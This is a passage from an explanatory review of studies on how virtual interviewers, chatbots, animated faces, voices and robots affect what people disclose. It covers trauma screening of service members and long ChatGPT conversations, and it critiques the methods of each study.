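Coders sorted what people said into three levels of intimacy. Nodding and self-disclosure both affected the middle level, which covers attitudes and wishes ("I like to go shopping"). The average score at that level was 33.75 with the nodding character, 24.88 with the staring one and 27.16 with the voice alone. Neither nodding nor self-disclosure significantly changed the total number of words or the score for the most intimate level, which includes feelings of guilt and things people are reluctant to tell.

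Even this gain came almost entirely from one group. The 19 people who met a nodding character that talked about itself throughout averaged 49.26. Since all the groups were the same size, the other two nodding groups must have averaged

(3 × 33.75 − 49.26) ÷ 2 ≈ 26.0

which falls between the averages for the staring character and the voice alone. So nodding made a difference only when combined with a full life story. A life story without a body seems to have backfired. People who heard only a voice scored 32.63 when it did not talk about itself and, by the same arithmetic, about 22.8 when it did so throughout.

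People's own impressions were the opposite. Those who met the nodding character rated their answers as less personal than the others did (6.16 out of 8, against 6.91 and 6.84). Kang and Gratch trust the coded transcripts more, which is reasonable, but they tested many outcomes and found contradictory results. At most, the experiment supports the idea that self-disclosure by a machine can work if it suits the kind of machine.

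### Rapport without more disclosure

Studies of text chatbots have since provided a larger body of evidence. In a 2020 study by Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues, a chatbot made small talk about subjects such as favourite holidays before asking sensitive questions. One version also described deep feelings and past experiences of its own, while another revealed less. Users disclosed more to the version that revealed more about itself.

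A 2025 meta-analysis by Qin, Nan and colleagues, *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, pooled 25 experiments of this kind with 4,525 participants. The experiments tested strategies such as empathy, small talk, humour, self-disclosure and referring back to what the user had said. These strategies made people rate the chatbot more highly (g = 0.45, on a scale similar to d) and improved psychological outcomes such as mood and stress (g = 0.49). Their effect on use of the chatbot was only 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.26.

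"Use" includes both how much people disclosed and whether they intended to use the chatbot again, so an effect on disclosure could be hidden in it. The effect on use was smaller in more recent studies, and Qin and colleagues suggest that the novelty has worn off or that people now expect more. They rated 11 of the 25 experiments as having a high risk of bias and only one as having a low risk. They excluded chatbots with a face or body. Their search stopped at the end of 2023, so few if any of the experiments can have used recent language models.

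In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4o tailored the machine's self-disclosure to each user. Participants first described a worry about their career. For one group, the model then invented five people who had solved a similar problem, and each participant chose one to talk to. A persona might say it had felt overwhelmed at its own job a few years earlier. A second group talked to a chatbot that made brief, generic remarks about itself, and a third group talked to one that said nothing about itself. The analysis covered 170 people.

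The tailored persona increased rapport. Users' agreement that they felt a bond with the agent averaged 4.26 out of 7, compared with 3.25 for the generic remarks and 2.89 for the plain chatbot. Users also seemed to reciprocate the persona's disclosures. After it disclosed something deep, the user's next message was deep 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent after its other messages.

Yet users disclosed least to the persona overall. GPT-4o also rated the depth of every message from 0 to 3:

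| Chatbot | Average depth before the main chat | Average depth during it |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored persona | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| Generic remarks about itself | 1.59 | 1.11 |
| No self-disclosure | 1.54 | 0.90 |

The persona group was already disclosing less before it met the persona, so the persona may not have discouraged disclosure. But disclosure fell about as much from the first stage to the second as it did with the plain chatbot, so there is no sign that the persona encouraged it either. The 62 per cent figure may just reflect personal moments in a conversation, when both sides talk about experiences. A persona with its own story also takes up some of the conversation, and users expressed slightly more sympathy towards it than towards the other chatbots.

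Oh and colleagues warn that a persona that pretends to have human experiences could create undue trust in areas such as mental health or trauma. Their results make that risk harder to justify as a way of helping people open up, because the persona's invented past made people feel closer to it but did not lead them to disclose more fully.

### Soldiers and trauma symptoms

The best-known evidence that rapport increases disclosure beyond the effect of anonymity comes from a 2017 paper by Lucas and colleagues, which reports two studies of American service members and veterans. After a deployment, service members complete the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, which goes into their military health record. It includes three yes-or-no questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. Many fear that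 they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they answer "yes".

The first study, in 2013, involved 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. Technical failures removed five. The other 24 answered the three questions on the official form, on an anonymised computer version, and in a spoken interview with a virtual human. The interview had the same three phases as SimSensei's, with the trauma questions in the clinical phase. Participants were alone in a private room, and the researchers told them that nobody would observe the interview and that nobody outside the research team would see the recording. Two coders, who did not know the purpose of the coding, marked each spoken answer as a yes or a no and agreed every time.

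The second study, in 2014 and 2015, recruited 132 serving and former members of the military, mostly veterans, and analysed data from 126. The researchers left out the official form because many participants had not recently deployed. Participants also filled in the PTSD Checklist, a standard questionnaire on symptom severity, and the researchers split them into two groups at the middle score.

| Participants | Official form | Anonymised form | Virtual human |
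|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (24 people) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Study 2 (126 people) | not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Study 2, milder symptoms (64) | not used | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Study 2, more severe symptoms (62) | not used | 1.95 | 1.92 |

*Average number of symptoms reported, out of three.*

In the first study, participants reported a total of 6 symptoms on the official form, 8 on the anonymised form and 19 to the virtual human. The difference between the virtual human and each form was statistically significant (p = .01 and p = .04). In the second study, the difference was much smaller and not significant overall (p = .08), but it was significant among people with milder symptoms (p < .001).

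Lucas and colleagues conclude that rapport increases disclosure "above and beyond anonymity". They reason that the anonymised form and the interview offered the same protection, so the virtual human's attentive manner must explain the extra symptoms people reported in the interview. In one respect this understates the result, because the interview offered less protection. It recorded people's faces and voices, which identify them more easily than the form's ticks beside a participant number.

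### Other explanations for the gap

In the first study, the interview and the form differed in their questions as well as in rapport. The form's question was whether a frightening or upsetting experience had left people "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled" in the past month. The virtual human asked about "any times recently when you felt jumpy or easily startled". Someone who had jumped at a car backfiring could mention it to the virtual human but truthfully answer no on the form. When the second study used the virtual human's wording on the form as well, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.16 symptoms. The two studies also had different participants, so wording may not explain the whole drop, but the first study's result is hard to interpret without ruling out an effect of wording.

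Even when the wording was identical, the form and the interview handled answers differently. On the form, people decided for themselves whether an experience was serious enough for a "yes", while in the interview they described the experience and a coder decided. Someone who had an occasional bad dream might not tick a box for it, but might mention it in response to a question that begins "Can you tell me about". This difference would matter most for people with mild or occasional symptoms, because those with severe symptoms would say yes either way. The second study found this pattern.

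Lucas and colleagues suggest instead that some people with low checklist scores were hiding their symptoms on paper, and that these symptoms emerged in the interview with the virtual human. Both explanations fit, but there is also a statistical one. The checklist and the anonymised form are both questionnaires, so anyone who under-reported on questionnaires that day, for whatever reason, would tend to land in the milder group and score low on the form. On a different kind of measure, that group's average would then rise and the other group's would fall, even if the virtual human had the same effect on everyone. The gaps of 0.36 and −0.03 lie about equally far above and below the overall gap of 0.16, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

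Another problem is that everyone completed the anonymised form before meeting the virtual human, so the form may have reminded them of experiences they then described. Lucas and colleagues reply that some people in the first study filled in the official form last, and that the gap between that form and the interview was the largest. As they acknowledge, this weakens the objection for the official form but not for the anonymised one. The order could also have reduced what people told the virtual human, if they wanted to be consistent with what they had already ticked.

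Neither study varied rapport. Comparing the virtual interviewer with one that asked the same open questions in the same voice, but never nodded or sympathised, would show how much the attentive behaviour contributes. Lucas and colleagues suggest a related test, an open-ended paper form without rapport-building. Until someone runs such a comparison in random order, the studies support only the claim that a spoken, open-ended interview with a virtual human elicits more reports of mild symptoms than a tick-box form does. They are weak evidence that rapport is the reason, especially since the chatbot experiments that did vary rapport found little effect on disclosure.

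The studies also give little reason to doubt that anonymity matters. The official and anonymised forms did not differ significantly in the first study, but 24 people are too few to settle the question. Lucas and colleagues cite a much larger military sample in which people who volunteered to answer anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official results showed.

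### Comparisons with human interviewers

A form is an easy comparison for a virtual human because it builds no rapport. DeVault and colleagues compared Ellie with human interviewers. Participants rated rapport at 74.42 after a face-to-face interview, 75.43 after one with the automatic Ellie and 80.71 after one with the human-operated version. The automatic Ellie and the human interviewers did not differ significantly, but the human-operated version did better than both. All the participants in this comparison who met Ellie believed the character was automatic.

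This is a remarkable result for a system with about 100 fixed utterances, but the researchers interviewed the three groups at different stages of a development project. They did not report assigning people to the groups at random, and the groups differed in age and in the share of men. The human interviewers were "semi-experts", not clinicians. The same interviewers also operated Ellie, and with similar judgement they built more rapport from behind an animated face than in person. DeVault and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable revealing sensitive things to what they think is a computer. If so, some of the apparent rapport may be relief at not facing a person.

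Rapport scores do not measure how much people disclosed, either. Lucas and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Pickard and colleagues in which people felt more comfortable disclosing to an automated virtual human than to a human interviewer. None of these studies gave the same patients both interviews in random order and checked their answers against an independent diagnosis, which researchers would need to do to show that patients tell a virtual human more than they tell a clinician.

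### What fuller reporting is worth

Virtual interviewers could be useful in medicine even if they are no better than clinicians. Effective treatments for PTSD exist, but a service member who denies symptoms at screening is unlikely to receive them. In the larger military sample, people who answered anonymously also showed more interest in getting care, so official screening probably misses some who would accept help. A virtual human could ask everyone the same questions in the same manner and pass the results to a clinician, the role DeVault and colleagues intended for SimSensei.

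People with milder symptoms may gain the most from an interview that catches a problem before it becomes severe. Their extra reports are also the most likely to be false alarms, since someone can have bad dreams after a year in Afghanistan without having a disorder. A clinician would have to follow up each report, and the studies did not measure how many would lead to a diagnosis.

Anonymity also limits the benefit. The service members spoke to the virtual human believing that their answers would stay within the research team. A clinic would have to know who had said what before it could offer any of them treatment, and people are cautious on the official form because it identifies them.

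## How a face, a voice and a body change what people say

Everyone who talked to Ellie saw the same animated face, so the experiments with Ellie can't show whether the face helped. People might have disclosed as much, or more, to the same voice coming from a blank screen.

An assistant may or may not have a face, it may use speech or text, and it may be a robot in the room, a character on a screen or a voice from a speaker. Products often change several of these at once. Replacing a text chatbot with a talking character adds both a face and a voice, so comparing the two can't show which one affected what people said. "Voice" can also refer to the computer speaking or the person speaking. In an audio self-interview, the computer speaks but the respondent types, whereas people using a voice assistant usually have to say their answers aloud as well.

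### One voice, with and without a face

Researchers have long suspected that a face makes people more guarded. In an early experiment by Sproull and colleagues, people gave more socially desirable answers to a human-like interface than to a text one, according to *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, a paper on methods in health research. Other researchers found little sign of this in social surveys.

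Lind, Schober and colleagues (2013), in *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?*, tested the effect of a face by itself. They questioned 235 people in a laboratory, using a live interviewer, a recorded voice alone, or one of two animated interviewers, one with more facial movement than the other. All four versions used the live interviewer's voice, and the researchers animated the faces by capturing that person's movements. The questions covered drinking, drug use and sex, and habits such as exercise and religious attendance. People with an animated interviewer heard the questions but clicked or typed their answers.

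A live interviewer differs from a recorded voice mainly in being physically present and having a visible face. The animated interviewers had a face, but no person was present. If people hold back because a person is present, their answers to the animated interviewers should resemble their answers to the recorded voice. If they hold back because they see a face, their answers should resemble those they give a live interviewer.

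The live-interviewer and voice-only groups answered ten questions differently, with the voice-only group generally disclosing more. On most of these ten, people also disclosed more to the voice alone than to either animated face. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2015) reports few if any differences between the animated interviewers and the human one. On some questions, people disclosed less to the face that moved more, and on the others the amount of movement made no difference. Lind and colleagues also found signs that people's comfort during the interview might explain part of the effect.

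The method of choosing the ten questions probably exaggerates the advantage of the voice. If the voice-only group happened to include more heavy drinkers, the drinking question would be more likely to make the list, and that group would also appear to disclose more than the two groups who saw animated faces, even if faces had no effect. Chance differences like this could even produce the whole pattern. That is unlikely, since much larger surveys have found a real gap between live interviewers and self-interviews, but the result needed repeating with other people and questions.

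### Open-ended questions

In a second test, reported in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, Pickard and Roster (2020) randomly assigned 158 students to a recorded voice, a human-like animated interviewer or a human interviewer, and asked them sensitive, open-ended questions. They measured disclosure by asking the students how much they had revealed and by having trained judges score the answers.

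Students disclosed significantly more to the voice alone than to the two interviewers with faces combined. The amount they disclosed to the animated interviewer and to the human one did not differ significantly. Pickard and Roster conclude that "the mere presence of a human face can inhibit disclosure".

The result agrees with the earlier experiment, and the open-ended questions make it more relevant to conversations with assistants. But it is weaker evidence about animated faces than the conclusion implies. The analysis combined the two groups with faces, so the human interviewer, who was also a live listener, could have accounted for much of the difference. The lack of a significant difference between the animated and human interviewers also doesn't show that they had the same effect. With about 53 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if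 it was about d = 0.55 or larger. The effect of believing that a person controlled Ellie was smaller, at about 0.39.

The finding also contrasts with people's stated preferences. *Better Data from AI Users*, a paper on a home robot for children, lists a 2016 study by Pickard, Roster and Chen in which people preferred an animated interviewer for more sensitive topics and a human for less sensitive ones. If people acted on that preference, they should have told the animated interviewer more in 2020. People may find an animated interviewer easier to talk to without telling it any more.

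In a New Zealand doctoral thesis, *Eliciting Information from Adults*, Hsu (2020) found that people would generally rather disclose to a human professional face to face than to an avatar. Hsu also compared two avatars, both voiced by a hidden person. One was a cartoon person whose lips moved with the speech but who otherwise only blinked and tilted its head. The other was a moving sound wave, much like the one Apple has used for Siri.

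People preferred the sound wave for embarrassing information, particularly about sex, and gave it more coherent accounts of an embarrassing event in their own lives. They also remembered a witnessed event better when the sound wave questioned them. The memory result suggests another reason to leave out the face, since an awkward cartoon may distract people. Distraction could make a story less coherent even if the teller was hiding nothing.

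### Faces that cannot react

The faces in these experiments moved as they spoke. Other researchers have tried simpler ones, and the results are much less consistent.

Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, varied whether a chatbot had a face separately from the quality of its conversation. They recruited 198 students and analysed the 165 who passed attention checks. Some students met a human interviewer, some filled in an online survey, and the rest typed to one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots had no face, and the other two had an animated face that looped regardless of what the student wrote.

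The chatbots also differed in how they made small talk. If a student mentioned hiking, a chatbot with relevant replies wrote that it had long wanted to try hiking and asked when the student had started. A chatbot with generic replies asked what else the student enjoyed. All four then asked the same questions about drinking, exercise and diet.

| | Drinks in a typical week | Days drunk in the past month |
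|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Online survey | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| All chatbots | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Chatbots with relevant replies | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Chatbots with generic replies | 5.9 | 4.2 |

*Average answers to the drinking questions.*

Students admitted to less drinking when a human asked, and less to the chatbots that gave relevant replies. Answers about fruit, vegetables and exercise hardly varied, which fits the idea that students were protecting their image on the more sensitive topic. But the evidence for the effect of relevant replies is not very strong. Of the two drinking questions, only the one about being drunk showed a significant difference (p = .019), and that was in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Besides showing understanding, the relevant replies also presented the chatbot as a person with a life of its own, for example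 by saying it wanted to try hiking, and this may be what made students more careful.

The looping face had no significant effect. Schuetzler and colleagues estimated that adding it to a chatbot with generic replies lowered reported drinking by 0.32 on a scale close to standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.34. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore

−0.32 ± 1.96 × 0.34, or about −0.99 to 0.35

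which includes both a large reduction and a moderate increase. With a chatbot that gave relevant replies, the estimated effect of the face was slightly positive. (Both readings assume the usual way of coding such a model.) The experiment leaves open what a face of this kind does.

A larger experiment also found no overall effect. Kang and Morie (2013) asked 294 people recruited online about breaches of social norms, such as telling lies, through either a text questionnaire or a character with no facial expressions. Neither using a character nor having the interviewer first admit to such breaches significantly changed how favourably people presented themselves. The only significant result was that, with a character that admitted its own misbehaviour, people who worry about how others see them gave less flattering accounts of themselves than people who worry less. The analysis was preliminary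 and tested several subgroups, so this result could easily be due to chance.

A picture of a person may even encourage people to disclose more. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Schlögl, 2023) summarises an online experiment in which 178 people typed answers to a chatbot whose icon was a stylised photograph of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle. People wrote longer and more detailed answers when the icon was the woman, especially about their greatest fears. They were also less likely to skip or dodge a question than people who saw the robot (10.00 against 15.15 per cent), but that works out at six people against ten, too small a difference to mean much. Schlögl points out that people answered in private and that a still picture may avoid the eeriness of a nearly human moving face.

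### A recorded face and a live one

The largest experiment on faces used real interviewers. In *Video in Survey Interviews* (2023), Conrad, Schober and colleagues asked 1,067 people the same 36 questions online. Some spoke to one of nine interviewers on a live video call, some watched recordings of the same interviewers reading the questions aloud, and some read the questions as text. The last two groups clicked or typed their answers.

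Twelve of the questions measured disclosure. Independent raters had judged how uncomfortable most people would be giving each possible answer, and each respondent's score was the average rating of their answers, from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.564 on live video, 0.588 with recorded video and 0.581 with text. People disclosed significantly less on live video than in either other group. Scores varied little from person to person, so even the small gap between live video and text amounts to roughly d = 0.3, judging from the standard errors.

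One question was how often people visited pornography sites. On live video, 28.6 per cent gave an answer the raters considered uncomfortable, compared with 38.0 per cent for text and 38.3 per cent for recorded video. People were also more likely to leave questions unanswered on live video, mainly those about sex and pornography. A second overall measure, the number of uncomfortable answers each person gave, did not differ significantly between the groups. The groups were also not perfectly comparable, because people had to book a live interview in advance and many of those invited never took part. Conrad and colleagues adjusted for education, age and similar differences, but couldn't adjust for everything that makes someone willing to book a video call with a stranger.

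On average, people disclosed slightly more to recorded faces than in response to text, though the difference was not significant (p = .110). They were significantly more candid with recorded faces about giving up a seat on a bus, volunteering and helping the homeless. An earlier study by Haan and colleagues also found similar levels of socially desirable answers with recorded video and text.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Lind and colleagues, whose animated interviewers couldn't react to answers either. Lind and colleagues compared a face and voice with a voice alone, while the video experiment compared a face and voice with text. If hearing the questions makes people a little more candid, as the Cook County survey suggested, the voice in the video experiment may have offset the loss of candor caused by the face. The settings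 also differed. A person who plays a recording at home is unlikely to feel watched by it, whereas someone in a laboratory who sees an animated head blink and turn might.

### More movement and more realism

Makers of virtual humans usually try to make faces move more naturally. In 2015, Conrad and colleagues tested how this affects an interview, using 73 participants. A hidden operator controlled a virtual interviewer whose face had one of two levels of movement. The interviewer could explain what a question meant in half the interviews, and could explain very little in the rest. Participants answered ordinary questions from American government surveys about housing, work and purchases. They answered on behalf of fictional people so that the researchers knew the right answers.

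In an experiment by Conrad and colleagues, people smiled and nodded more at the character whose face moved more, but they also rated it as less natural. The extra movement did not make their answers more accurate. When the character could explain the questions, people answered more accurately, looked at it more and found it more personal. The experiment did not measure disclosure, but it does show that smiling at a character is poor evidence of liking it. The researchers acknowledged that some of the smiles could have come from discomfort.

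It also adds to what Schuetzler and colleagues found. Conversational skill made answers more accurate when people had nothing to hide, but it may have made people less candid about drinking. An interviewer that follows what people say can clear up misunderstandings, but people may also feel that it is able to judge them.

Von der Pütten and colleagues, however, found that people shared more with a character that behaved more realistically, whether they thought a person or a computer controlled it, according to *Talking surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2026). The experiment in *Talking surveys* is one of the first with a photorealistic character run by a language model. In it, 80 people in Britain answered two personality-type questionnaires, and either the character or a text chatbot asked follow-up questions. People spoke to the character and typed to the chatbot.

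People gave more informative and detailed answers to the character, though they were no more satisfied with it. Some found the character eerie or disliked the delay before it replied. The longer answers may have little to do with the face, because speaking is faster than typing. Krajcovic and colleagues cite other research in which people who spoke their survey answers covered more topics than people who typed them. The follow-up questions were not chosen to be embarrassing, so the experiment is better evidence of how much effort people put into their answers than of how candid they were.

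A human-like appearance can also change how people respond to what a machine says about itself. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked like either a machine or a person. The counsellor disclosed either nothing about its own feelings, a little or a lot. When it looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it disclosed a little, and less close if it disclosed deep emotions. When it looked human, closeness generally rose with the depth of its disclosures. Jang and colleagues had students rate the counsellor but did not measure what the students revealed. The pattern resembles one Kang and Gratch found in 2014, when people disclosed more to a nodding character when it told its life story, but not to a voice without a body.

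### Why one face can both help and inhibit

A face usually means that someone is there who can see the speaker, notice a hesitation and think less of them. Schuetzler and colleagues point to two old arrangements that hide the listener's face, the confessional booth and the psychoanalyst's couch. In both, the speaker knows someone is listening but doesn't have to watch that person react.

A face also signals interest. It makes an exchange feel more like a conversation, and people generally put more effort into a conversation than into a form. In the video experiment, people on live video were less likely than those who read text to give the same answer to every item in a list, a common sign of not trying (1.7 per cent, against 7.7 per cent). About 74 per cent were very satisfied with the survey, compared with 52 per cent of the text group. They also felt more comfortable with the live interviewer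 than others did with the recorded one, yet they were the least candid of the three groups.

People can become less candid as rapport grows, because someone who likes an interviewer has more reason to care what the interviewer thinks. This may be why experimenters can often make people like a virtual human more without getting them to reveal more.

Friendliness and the feeling of being watched probably depend on the face to different degrees. Even a still photograph makes a chatbot seem friendlier, but it gives no sign that anyone is watching, while a live face clearly does. In the video experiment, well over half of the people who saw recorded interviewers felt that the survey was more private than an in-person interview, about the same share as for text. Only about a quarter of those on live video felt that way. If this is right, a face should discourage disclosure more when there are more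 signs that someone behind it is taking in the answers.

Many of the results fit the idea that people disclose less when they feel watched. People disclosed more with the photograph and less with the live face, while the recorded and looping faces made little clear difference. In the experiment by Lind and colleagues, people disclosed less to the face that moved more on some questions. But neither of the animated faces in that experiment could respond, and both still seemed to reduce disclosure. Natural movement copied from a real interviewer may be enough to make people feel watched, even if they would say that nobody was there. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, telling users "no one is watching" would not fully cancel the effect of a lifelike face.

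The effect of a face also depends on what people are asked to reveal. Disclosure fell most clearly on questions with embarrassing answers, such as those about sex, drugs and pornography. It rose most clearly when people had to describe something at length with little risk of disgrace, such as their greatest fear or their own personality. A face seems to help when people hold back from lack of effort and to hurt when they hold back from shame. Pickard and Roster's experiment tested both at once, because its questions were open-ended and sensitive. The voice without a face did better, so shame apparently mattered more than effort.

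People probably also differ in how they respond to a face. In the flatmate experiment by Kang and Gratch, people who were more socially anxious disclosed more to a virtual human. But Schuetzler and colleagues cite work in which more human-like characters made people with social phobia more anxious. Such people may find an animated face easier to talk to than a real one, but harder than no face at all.

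A proper test of this explanation would vary the face, whether it reacts and how shameful the topic is in a single experiment. Until then, the explanation mainly reconciles results that would otherwise conflict. In practice, an assistant could show its face while explaining itself or chatting, and hide it before asking about drug use or sex.

### Speaking instead of typing

Hearing a machine's voice doesn't appear to make people more guarded, since the voice without a face did best in both laboratory comparisons. However, having to speak may make them more guarded.

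The older evidence mostly involves human interviewers. Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned people to answer questions on a computer or to an interviewer over an intercom, and found fewer socially desirable answers on the computer. People on the intercom couldn't see the interviewer's face, so seeing a face isn't necessary for people to hold back. The difference could come from speaking aloud or from having a live listener.

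*Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* (Schober, Conrad and colleagues, 2015) compared interviews by text message and by voice. According to Krajcovic and colleagues' summary, people disclosed less by voice. People can answer text messages when they like, so some of the difference may come from having time to think or to wait until they are alone.

In *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, Oates, Crichton and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people to different modes for 154 online interviews with sensitive questions. They found little evidence that the mode changed what people said or how they felt about the interview, but each of the seven conditions had only about 22 people, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The clearest difference was that fewer people were eligible for the audio and video interviews, and fewer completed them. If the most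 private people avoid cameras and microphones, results from those who remain will underestimate how much speaking aloud discourages disclosure.

The best evidence on current assistants comes from a randomised study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions, none of which had a face: text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was warmer and more expressive. They also assigned people to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

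A language model then scored each conversation for disclosure of information, thoughts and feelings. People disclosed more by text than by either voice, even though they spent less time on it. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. People disclosed more to the engaging voice than to the neutral one overall, but not more about their feelings.

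Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private than speaking, especially in public. This is probably part of the explanation. Other people can overhear a user who speaks to an assistant on a bus or in a shared flat, whatever the user believes about the machine.

But the versions also differed in what the assistant said. The text version was ordinary ChatGPT, while the researchers had written special instructions for both voices that changed their words as well as their sound. About 47 per cent of the text version's messages contained an empathetic response, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one. The text version also talked about itself about as much as users talked about themselves, which may have encouraged them to say more. The voices more often ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space. Fang and colleagues think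 this may be because the voice sometimes cut people off. Users also had less practice with speech, and about 70 per cent had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before.

The comparison of disclosure was also exploratory rather than one of the study's main outcomes. It shows fairly well that people confided less in these two voice products than in the text one, but not that speech itself was the reason. A better test would give the same replies in speech and text, in a room where nobody could overhear, and would separate the effect of hearing the assistant from the effect of answering aloud.

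People who speak less openly can still reveal as much, because a recording captures information that typed words do not, such as their tone and what is happening in the background. The studies of disclosure measure only what people chose to put into words.

### Robots, screens and speakers

A robot takes up space in the room and can turn towards the person speaking. If a face on a screen makes people feel they have an audience, a body might do so more strongly. The evidence for bodies is thinner than for faces or voices, and the study designs make it hard to isolate the body's effect.

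*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) describes three experiments that Guy Laban and colleagues ran in a soundproof laboratory. The 114 participants each answered personal questions from three partners in random order: a person, a small humanoid robot called NAO, and a Google Nest Mini, a smart speaker with no face or body. A hidden operator ran both machines from a script, and the person followed a strict protocol.

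| Experiment | People | Questions per partner | Answers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1 | 78 |
| 2 | 27 | 2 | 162 |
| 3 | 61 | 2 | 366 |

The topics included money, work, family and, in the third experiment, physical and mental health. Every participant spoke to all three partners, so individual differences in talkativeness largely cancel out. This makes the design more sensitive than one that puts different people in each group.

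*Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) reports that people brought up much the same themes with all three partners, with no significant differences. The questions largely set the themes, which makes this finding less informative than it sounds. If a robot asks someone about money, they will talk about money. Themes are also a poor measure of depth, since a person can mention debts to one partner and tell another the amount.

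Chiang and colleagues then took 560 things that 21 students had told a robot running GPT-3.5 over five sessions and compared them with messages that other people had sent to licensed therapists online. About 91 per cent fitted into one of the topic groups found in the therapy messages. People therefore do raise recognisable personal concerns with a robot, but the study can't show whether they do so as readily as with a therapist, because the two sets came from different people in different circumstances and the students were answering the robot's prompts.

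Laban's group found earlier that people share more with a human than with a humanoid robot, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the robot's body from the effect of its being a machine.

Comparing a robot with a character on a screen comes closer to isolating the effect of a physical body. *Better Data from AI Users* lists a 2007 experiment in which Powers and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a computer character than to a humanoid robot. *The virtual and the physical* discusses two studies in which a virtual character and a physical robot also had different effects on disclosure. In those studies, the character had a stylised human face with a mouth that always smiled, and it moved its eyes as well as its head. The robot looked abstract, like a household product, had no mouth and could shift its gaze only by turning its whole head. The difference may therefore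 come from the smile or the eyes rather than the body.

Confiding in a robot can help people in other ways. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites two studies in which people in a bad mood benefited more from confiding in a robot than from writing in a journal or posting on social media. But people can feel better after talking without having revealed more than they would have written. There is little reason so far to think that a physical body leads people to reveal more, and some reason to think that they reveal more to a character on a screen.

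### The evidence side by side

| Feature varied | Comparison | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animated face | Same or similar voice without a face | Less disclosure on sensitive questions | Moderate: two laboratory experiments agree (Lind and colleagues; Pickard and Roster) |
| Live face on video | Text on a screen | Less disclosure on one of two measures | Moderate: large sample, but a live listener and speech came with the face (Conrad and colleagues, 2023) |
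| Recorded, looping or expressionless face | Text on a screen | No clear difference | Moderate for recorded faces, weak for the others |
| Still picture of a person | Picture of a robot, or a plain circle | Longer and deeper answers, mainly about fears | Weak: one online experiment (Schlögl) |
| More facial movement | Less facial movement | Less disclosure on some questions | Weak |
| Speaking with an AI assistant | Typing to it | Less disclosure | Moderate for the products tested, weak for speech itself (Fang and colleagues) |
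| Physical robot | Character on a screen | Less disclosure to the robot in one experiment | Weak: designs differed in more than the body |
| Physical robot | Smart speaker | Same themes | Weak: the questions largely set the themes |

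## How disclosure grows with use outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, but people may talk to the same assistant for months. What they tell it in the first half hour may not reliably predict what they tell it in the hundredth conversation.

### Social penetration theory

Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published social penetration theory in 1973 to explain how people become close. In their theory, disclosure has breadth (the range of topics a person talks about) and depth (how private the information is). Strangers start with safe subjects. If the exchange is rewarding and has few drawbacks, they come to trust each other, cover more subjects and go into more private detail. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a loop in which disclosure increases closeness, which leads to more disclosure.

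A chatbot has no private life to reveal in return, and invented confidences had mixed effects in the experiments on reciprocal disclosure. The theory still predicts that users will disclose more as they keep using a system, that the increase will be gradual, and that the most private things will come last. An increase alone would not confirm the theory, because people may also disclose more if they use an assistant more often or for different tasks.

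### Long conversations

Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test within single conversations, *Chatbot Confessions*. In August 2025 they collected conversations that people had shared through public links and that search engines had indexed. They analysed 100,342 of them, examining only what users had written: 87,035 from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Google Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft Copilot.

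Detection had two stages. First, fixed search patterns found items with a standard format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced them with coded placeholders. A language model running on the researchers' own machine then looked for disclosures that depend on context, such as a mention of an illness or an employer. It sorted these disclosures into 44 types and rated each one on how sensitive it was, how identifying it was, and whether the user had given the actual information. Asking about the format of social security numbers therefore scored lower than typing one in.

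The software found privacy risks in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1 per cent. It rated about three-quarters of the individual disclosures as low risk and 23 per cent as high or critical. Locations, mostly addresses, made up 39 per cent of the disclosures, personal details such as names and jobs 25 per cent, and health information less than 4 per cent.

Of the 2,036 conversations with more than about 15,000 characters of user text, 407 (20.0 per cent) contained privacy risks, about 2.5 times the rate in shorter conversations. Those 407 conversations contained 1,182 disclosures. Of these, 12.6 per cent came in the first quarter of the conversation, 12.1 per cent in the second, 15.3 per cent in the third and 60.0 per cent in the last.

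Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may become less careful as they grow comfortable. They also acknowledge that people may give background first and specifics later, or that complicated problems may take longer and need more personal detail. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

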